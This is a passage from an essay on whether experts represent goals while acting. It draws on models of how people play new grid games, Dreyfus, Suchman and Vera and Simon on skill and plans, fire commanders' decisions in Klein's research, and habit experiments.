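Here *n* is the length of the line the move would create for the player, as long as that line could still lead to a win. *m* is the length of the line the opponent could have made on the same square, usually minus a half because people tend to value attack over defence. The last term favours squares near the centre, where *d* is the distance from the centre.

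In a game that requires four in a row, making a line of three adds 2³ = 8 to a move's value, and stopping the opponent from making three adds 2²·⁵, or about 5.7. If the move wins, a bonus raises the first of these terms to 2⁵ = 32. The model usually chooses a move with a high value, but not always the highest. The winning condition comes from the rules, so the model can play a new game without practice.

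The main alternative, the Expert Gamer, looks about five moves ahead and evaluates the whole board. Collins and colleagues based it on van Opheusden's model of experienced players. They also tested a Random Gamer, which picks legal moves at random, and a standard program that searches far more than the Expert Gamer.

The Intuitive Gamer matched people best in all three tasks. Across 9,892 moves, it typically gave the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice what the Random Gamer did. It explained people's moves best in 37 of 41 games. When people predicted the next move in someone else's game, their predictions were further from the Expert Gamer's than from random choice, partly because the Expert Gamer often favoured strong moves that a beginner wouldn't think of.

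The same was true of people's judgments before playing. The researchers calculated each game's expected payoff for the first player from people's estimates and from games that each model played against itself:

| Model | Share of the variation in people's judgments it explained |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 81% |
| Expert Gamer | 65% |
| Program with much more search | 60% |
| Random Gamer | 47% |

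People's answers varied enough that no model could be expected to explain much more than 82 per cent of the variation. Their judgments were reasonably accurate, explaining 62 per cent of the variation in the correct payoffs for the 78 games where the researchers could estimate them. The Intuitive Gamer needs about 500 times fewer evaluations of the board than the Expert Gamer.

People can handle a new game sensibly with very little look-ahead if they know what counts as winning. When the researchers removed the goal from the Intuitive Gamer model, it matched people's judgments less well. But the model also did poorly on some of the stranger games, such as those where completing a line loses the game. Late in a game, when there were fewer moves to consider, models that looked further ahead matched people about as well as the Intuitive Gamer did.

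These results don't show that experts look only one step ahead in new situations. The games all involved placing pieces on a grid, so they were mostly new combinations of known parts. An expert on such games might recognise useful patterns in a new one, look further ahead, or do both. Collins and colleagues also didn't test whether their Expert Gamer plays like human experts.

The Intuitive Gamer's one step is also hard to compare with the four to six moves that people look ahead in van Opheusden's model, and many of those people had recently learned their game too. The two models score positions differently, and van Opheusden's team adjusted theirs to each person, while the Expert Gamer always searched the same amount. The comparison within each study is more informative than the number of moves. People look ahead little when a game is completely new, and seem to look further as they become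 familiar with it.

### How recognition helps look-ahead

Recognition can make looking ahead easier, so the two are not necessarily alternatives. If they were, this pattern would be surprising, because experience should then reduce the need to look ahead. A player with 30 legal moves at each turn has 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sequences of four moves to consider, but only 3⁴ = 81 if recognition narrows the choice to three plausible moves at each turn.

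Recognition may also speed up each step. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger four-in-a-row players were better at rebuilding the game's important patterns in a memory test. They suggest that a player who sees these patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and therefore plan further ahead. This would also explain why masters thought of the best move first and could still list several others. But a player may never examine a good move that recognition leaves out, as happened when strong players missed the shorter checkmate because they had seen a familiar one.

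Outside games, looking further ahead may be less useful. A chess player knows what each move will do to the board and is uncertain only about the opponent's reply, but the chiefs at the pumping station couldn't predict whether foam would stay on a burning tank. If a plan depends on predicting five steps correctly, and each prediction has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. It may then be better to take one step, see what happens and think again.

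A fire also keeps spreading while the commander thinks, unlike a chess position, which stays the same. Four minutes of thought might improve the commander's choice and still leave the crew worse off. None of these experiments measured the harm caused by delay, and nobody compared the fire commanders' first options with what they would have chosen given more time. The commanders may have been right to act on their first option even if it was no better than a weaker chess player's first move, because waiting for a better one could have done more harm than good.

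## Whether experts represent the goal while they act

An expert who looks ahead must represent a goal in some form, because they need some way to tell a good result from a bad one. It is less clear whether an expert who acts immediately does too. Some philosophers and social scientists argue that a skilled person can act well without representing a goal, even unconsciously.

### Skill without a goal in mind

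The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Intelligence without representation* (2002), divides the learning of a skill into five stages. A novice driver follows rules, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. By the third stage, so many things might matter that the driver has to choose a plan in order to ignore most of them. At the fourth stage, the driver senses on a wet curve that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert slows down correctly without deciding anything. On this account, people choose goals deliberately while they are becoming experts.

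Dreyfus's main example is a tennis swing. A beginner tries to hold the racket perpendicular to the court, while an expert's arm simply moves into position in response to the ball, the court and the running opponent. The expert feels a tension when something is off and moves in a way that relieves it, but can't say what the ideal position would be. Dreyfus takes this idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who compared it to the way people looking at a picture move to the distance from which they see it best.

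Dreyfus admits that it sounds like magic for a tennis player's arm to move towards the right position if nothing in the player represents that position. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher doesn't need to know where the object is, but the person giving the clues does.

His answer draws on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who thought that experience shapes brain activity into something like a landscape of hills and valleys. Activity tends to move downhill, following the slope at each point, as a river reaches the bottom of a valley without any representation of where the bottom is.

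A simple version has only one quantity, the angle *x* of the racket. Suppose that practice has produced a valley with its lowest point at *c*:

*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *c*)²/2

If the racket's angle *x* changes at a rate equal to the downward slope, then d*x*/d*t* = *c* − *x*. If *c* is 90 degrees and the racket starts at 70, the angle at first increases at 20 degrees per unit of time, then more slowly as it approaches 90. The movement depends only on the slope at the current angle.

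Whether *c* is a represented goal depends on how the brain stores the valley. If *c* is a separate setting that something else in the brain can change, it is at least like the dial on a thermostat. But if the valley's shape depends on thousands of connections that practice has adjusted together, there is no separate setting to change, and the player would need new practice to aim for a different result.

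Dreyfus's view seems to be the second, which predicts that experts will fail the goal-change test while they are absorbed. But suppose a player decides mid-rally to lose the point and hits the next ball into the net. Dreyfus could reply that the player has stopped responding to the game and started to deliberate. Unless he has some other way to identify absorbed action, no immediate change of goal could count against his view.

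His account of expertise also allows goals a larger role than his account of tennis does. He writes that the expert, at the fifth stage, "sees how to achieve his goal". He may mean that the goal appears in the situation and not as a separate thought. Even so, a player can do without a represented goal much more easily in a tennis swing than in chess, another of his examples, where the player has to see what the position requires.

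### Plans as resources for action

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), makes a related argument against the assumption that people act by carrying out plans. She was studying a photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had made that assumption. To explain her alternative, she contrasts a European navigator, who charts a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk, who sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat.

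Suchman argues that all action is basically like that of the Trukese navigator, even when people have plans. A plan has to be vague because nobody can foresee the exact circumstances. It is like a map, which can leave out most detail because the traveller will see the terrain. Afterwards, people describe what they did as if it had followed the plan. They may even choose the goal after acting, when they come across something they like and decide they had been aiming for it.

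An experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel shows how readily people find a purpose in what has happened. Students put yes/no questions about their personal problems to someone in another room whom they believed to be a counsellor. The answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. When two answers conflicted, some students decided that the counsellor had changed their mind after learning more. If people can find intentions behind random answers, they can probably find them behind their own past actions too.

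The example of the Trukese navigator supports the claim that experts can act without a plan, but not the claim that they can act without representing a goal. The navigator can't describe his course, but he can point towards his destination at any moment. This suggests that he represents where he is going without having planned how to get there. The evidence would be stronger if he could also turn towards a different island mid-voyage without having practised the new route.

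Suchman complained in 1995 that readers often took her to mean that generalisation of any kind is impossible. She accepted that general formulations exist, are useful and affect what people do on particular occasions. Her position is therefore compatible with a goal that influences an action without specifying its steps.

### Representation without awareness

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defend the older view that thinking is symbol processing. They object to Suchman's claim, in the 1987 version of her book, that canoeists running rapids may plan a route but effectively abandon it once they have to respond to the currents. They reply that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids, and add that stunt performers often say 99 per cent of their work is planning.

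More importantly, they argue that most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information, not fixed sequences. A good plan for the rapids includes ways to recover after drifting off the route. This narrows the disagreement, because people following such a strategy settle many of the details as circumstances arise, as Suchman says they must.

Vera and Simon also argue that a person can represent something without being aware of it. They describe an experienced driver's response to a bend with a rule: if the road curves left, turn left. The driver notices neither the visual processing that detects the curve nor the muscle movements that turn the wheel, but Vera and Simon think the brain must still contain symbols for the curve and the turn. Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, rejects the assumption that processes in the brain are similar in kind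 to the symbols people write and read.

Even if Vera and Simon are right about the symbols, their rule links a situation to an action without representing a goal. A driver who had only this rule would follow the road wherever it went. Vera and Simon point out that at a fork, other rules must direct attention to whichever branch counts as "the road". For someone driving to a particular place, the right branch depends on the destination, so the driver may need a represented goal at the fork but not on the bend before it.

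### Thought and automatic skill together

*Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action* (Ivy, 2023) surveys this debate, setting Dreyfus against philosophers who think skilled action requires intelligent control. One of them is Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, who criticises what she calls the "just do it" view in her book *Thought in Action* (2016). Montero argues that experts often think about what they are doing without harming their performance, and that even speed chess players guide their moves with conscious thought. Other experts report the opposite. The climber Adam Ondra, for example, has said he "blacks out" during complicated sequences. Such reports can't settle whether experts represent a goal while they act, partly because a goal could guide someone who isn't conscious of it.

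Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed a more detailed account in *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016). They think deliberate and automatic control usually work together, with deliberate control handling strategy and automatic processes handling most of the execution. Deliberate control contributes more when conditions are harder. For example, a driver might decide to let a lorry merge, but steer and brake without much thought. On this account, a goal can guide an action even if the expert never thinks about the individual movements.

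A patient known as HM provides some evidence that people can store a skill separately from its aim. After brain surgery, he could not remember anything new for more than a few minutes, but he got better over several days at drawing while looking in a mirror. Ivy reports that Jason Stanley and John Krakauer point out that he still needed instructions every morning on what to do. This suggests that he needed the aim to begin the task, though not necessarily to make each pencil stroke.

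Ivy argues that some actions are both automatic and intelligent. In one study of cricket, professional batsmen outperformed novices even with as little as 80 milliseconds to react, too little time to decide consciously on an adjustment. But their adjustments could also be finely tuned cached responses. To test whether a goal guides them, researchers could tell the batsmen just before the ball arrives to protect the wicket instead of trying to score, and see whether their adjustments change.

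### Goals in the recognition-primed model

The recognition-primed model of fire commanders' decisions includes represented goals, although people sometimes cite the research on commanders as evidence against such goals. Klein and colleagues propose that commanders match a situation to a prototype by its goals as well as its visible cues and causes. Their checklist of what commanders took into account included three broad goals: search and rescue, controlling the fire, and saving property.

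A fire at a chemical plant shows how commanders can put these goals in order. Foam is the best way to smother a chemical fire, but nearby storage tanks might have exploded, and water is better for cooling them. Using both at once would have diluted the foam. A novice might have started with the foam, but the commander first cooled the tanks with water until the steam and heat waves coming off them showed that an explosion was unlikely. He then turned off the water and applied foam to the fire.

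Another commander sent a crew inside a burning house to attack the fire. Breaking some windows at the back and spraying water through them might have been quicker, but it would have driven the fire further into the house. Questioning revealed that this other approach might be right if nobody was inside, if the house wasn't worth saving, or if the fire threatened the neighbouring buildings. So the right action depended on what was worth saving. This resembles a goal-change test, but it took place in conversation, with plenty of time to think.

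Neither case proves that the commander used a goal to choose his actions, because a prototype can include a goal that plays no part in that choice. A better test is what commanders do when the usual steps won't work.

### The overpass rescue

The woman hanging from a highway sign after jumping off an overpass presented this kind of problem. Two firefighters had climbed out without safety ropes and were holding her arms and legs. The lieutenant in charge needed to secure her quickly without putting them in more danger. In less than a minute after arriving, he went through four options:

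| Option | What the lieutenant expected | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsley harness, the standard device | It straps on from the front, and she was face down. Turning her over would endanger her and the crew, and attaching it from behind would strain her back. | Rejected |
| Howd strap, another standard device | It also attaches from the front, with the same problems. | Rejected |
| Howd strap used in a different way | He couldn't think of a method simple enough to explain to the crew. | Rejected |
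| Ladder belt | It has a single buckle, goes on easily from behind, and could be tied by rope to the crew above. | Chosen |

The lieutenant compared each of these options with what he needed it to do, but never compared two of them with each other. If he had only needed to recognise a rescue and produce the usual response, the harness would have been the right choice. He rejected it because he expected it to strain the woman's back, which tests the next day confirmed. That expectation could count against the harness only if he had some idea of an acceptable outcome.

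He had never used a ladder belt in this way. He knew the belt's properties because he recognized it, and his goal made those properties relevant. This is good evidence that an expert can use a represented goal within seconds and without comparing options.

Dreyfus could accept most of this. He thinks people deliberate when their usual way of coping is blocked, and the woman's position blocked the standard method. The rescue therefore doesn't show that the lieutenant would have needed a goal if the harness had fitted. But if experts need a goal whenever the standard response fails, they will need one in many unfamiliar situations.

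The rescue also shows that knowing the goal isn't always enough to find the best solution, which in this case was probably to tie a rope around the woman's wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of ropes as important rescue tools. The lieutenant knew what he wanted to achieve and knew what a rope was, but he thought of using one only afterwards.

The crew were trying to fit a Howd strap as well as the ladder belt, so that they could lift the woman up, when she began to slide off the sign. The lieutenant decided to lower her instead, towards a ladder that another crew had raised from the highway below. But ladder belts fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and this one was far too big for a slender woman. She slipped through it and fell into the arms of the crew on the ladder.

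The lieutenant had considered whether his crew could get the belt onto her, but apparently not whether it would hold her. Still, he had ordered the ladder raised when the truck arrived, and he switched from lifting her to lowering her as soon as that became the better way to get her to safety. Someone following a stored routine for lifting people would probably have been slower to switch.

### The laundry-chute fire

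In the apartment building with the burning laundry chute, the captain saw flames along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing and decided that he could no longer contain the fire without great risk to the residents. Klein and colleagues write that his dominant goal shifted from putting out the fire to search and rescue.

The front staircase had mattered little until then, but it was now the residents' way out, so he made protecting it a priority. He sent a crew to search the fourth floor and called for reinforcements, then worked out where to put them after making the call. He seems to have chosen the new goal first and the details later. The firefighters got about 20 people out.

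This case does not show that the captain passed the goal-change test, because the fire had changed along with the goal. He may have recognised a second kind of fire, for which he had already learned to call for help and evacuate, and so replaced one cached response with another. In a cleaner test, the fire would stay the same and only its importance would change, for example if he learned that everyone had already left the building.

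Commanders don't always change goals so quickly. Klein and colleagues mention as a potential weakness that commanders keep trying to put out fires when they should give up. They describe one commander who did give up, after a restaurant fire spread through a downtown high-rise. He abandoned that building and several others so his crews could stop the fire at the surrounding alleys. A subordinate strongly disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire.

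An officer who persists too long may still be using a represented goal to choose each action. The officer might move hoses, call for more water and try a different entrance, all to put out the fire, but hold on to the goal itself out of habit. A person may adapt flexibly in pursuit of a goal and still be slow to notice that it is no longer worth pursuing, so the goal-change test can give different results for the choice of actions and the choice of goal.

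### How the interviews may have produced goals

The first question on the interviewers' list for each important decision was about its objective. The coding sheet then listed possible objectives, including search and rescue, evacuation and speed. An officer who had acted without a goal in mind could still have given a sensible answer, much as Garfinkel's students found sense in random advice.

The analysis also made goals more prominent. To keep the count manageable, Klein and colleagues recorded a change in a commander's understanding of a situation only if new information had changed a goal or subgoal. Most incidents had three to five such changes. The count leaves out any changes in understanding that didn't change the commander's goals.

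The officers' actions are better evidence than the objectives they gave. The lieutenant's order for a ladder belt and his decision to lower the woman are hard to explain unless he had some idea of the outcome he wanted. The laundry-chute captain's account is weaker evidence, because he gave it more than three years after the December 1981 fire and because a stored response could explain his orders.

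### Changing the goal in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing the goal. The standard method comes from animal research. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the rats ill to give them an aversion to the pellets. When they next had access to the lever, rats that had earned only 100 pellets pressed it less, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing, which suggests that the extra training had turned the action into a habit.

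Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported a similar effect in people in 2009. Participants pressed buttons to earn snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day made less effort to earn that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce inflexible habits in people through long training.

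These failures suggest that people often keep track of whether an action is still worthwhile, even after a lot of practice. But the training may not have been long enough, and people may pay closer attention in a laboratory than in daily life.

Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, found that habits may be present without showing. Their experiment worked as follows:

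1. Participants learned which key to press for each symbol on a screen, and practised for four days.
2. The researchers changed some of the pairings, and the participants learned the new ones.
3. The researchers controlled how long participants had between seeing a symbol and having to respond.

People pressed the new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when they had to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after seeing a symbol. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that the symbol had prompted people to prepare the old response, which they could replace if they had time.

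This result may explain why Dreyfus's account suits tennis better than firefighting. A player returning a fast serve has about half a second, so a stored response might come out before the player can revise it. Even a commander who decides in 30 seconds has 50 times as long as the 0.6 seconds at the upper end of the range in that result. However, a complex decision may take much longer to revise than a key press, and commanders have practised for decades rather than four days.

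The experiment also changed which key was correct, but the participants' goal was still to press the correct key. It therefore shows that an old response can override a new instruction, but it doesn't show that people who pressed the old key had stopped representing their goal. None of these experiments tested experts at their own work.

### Goals discovered during action

The laboratory tasks and the argument for represented goals usually start with a clear objective, which Klein thinks is unusual in practical work. In *Flexecution as a Paradigm for Replanning* (2007), he used the term "flexecution", short for flexible execution, for revising goals as well as plans because of what people learn while carrying out a plan. Ordinary replanning only looks for another way to reach the same goal.

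For example, a town might set out to build a larger car park because shoppers complain that they can't find a space. During the work, officials discover that commuters fill the existing spaces all day, so they might limit how long anyone can park to free those spaces for shoppers. Their original goal was to add spaces, but they have learned that they wanted shoppers to be able to park.

Klein's account is close to Suchman's point that people often recognise a goal only after they reach it. But a goal adopted only after the action is over can't have guided any of it. One discovered halfway through can guide the rest, though it can't explain what came before. Klein's account therefore counts against the view that a person must have a definite goal before starting. It doesn't show that people act without any goal, since the officials needed at least a rough idea of what would count as an improvement.

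### Local and lasting goals

Getting a woman safely off a highway sign is a local goal, which comes from one situation and ends with it. A lasting goal would organise what someone does across many situations, including those that don't obviously call for it. For example, a fire officer who wanted above all to reduce deaths from fire might fight fires, inspect buildings, argue for smoke alarms and press for a larger budget. An officer could use local goals skilfully at every fire without having this lasting goal.

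The best evidence from the fire commanders concerns local goals. In most incidents, an emergency call had already given the officer a goal, and the usual priorities came with the job. The Trukese navigator's goal lasts longer, but still only for one voyage.

Some decisions reflect concerns that outlast a single incident. The lieutenant at the overpass said his main concern was the safety of his crew. The officer who decided not to break into an empty house during a gas leak was thinking about the public's image of firefighters. Another officer, whose crew was finishing at one fire when a second call came in, had to decide whether they were fresh enough to go.

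These concerns might be lasting goals, or they might be constraints on how an officer pursues the immediate goal. An officer who always withdraws a crew from a dangerous roof may have a lasting goal of protecting firefighters, or may have learned to respond to a particular danger. It is hard to tell which from the interviews, because most officers described only one incident and none of the questions covered what they did between emergencies.

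Barnett and Gillen's examples, such as curing cancer, require an aim that lasts through years of changing obstacles. The overpass rescue shows that an expert can keep an aim through several failed options in a few minutes, but it doesn't show what keeps an aim in place for years. A goal in one person's mind could do that, but so could a job, an institution or a series of instructions from other people.
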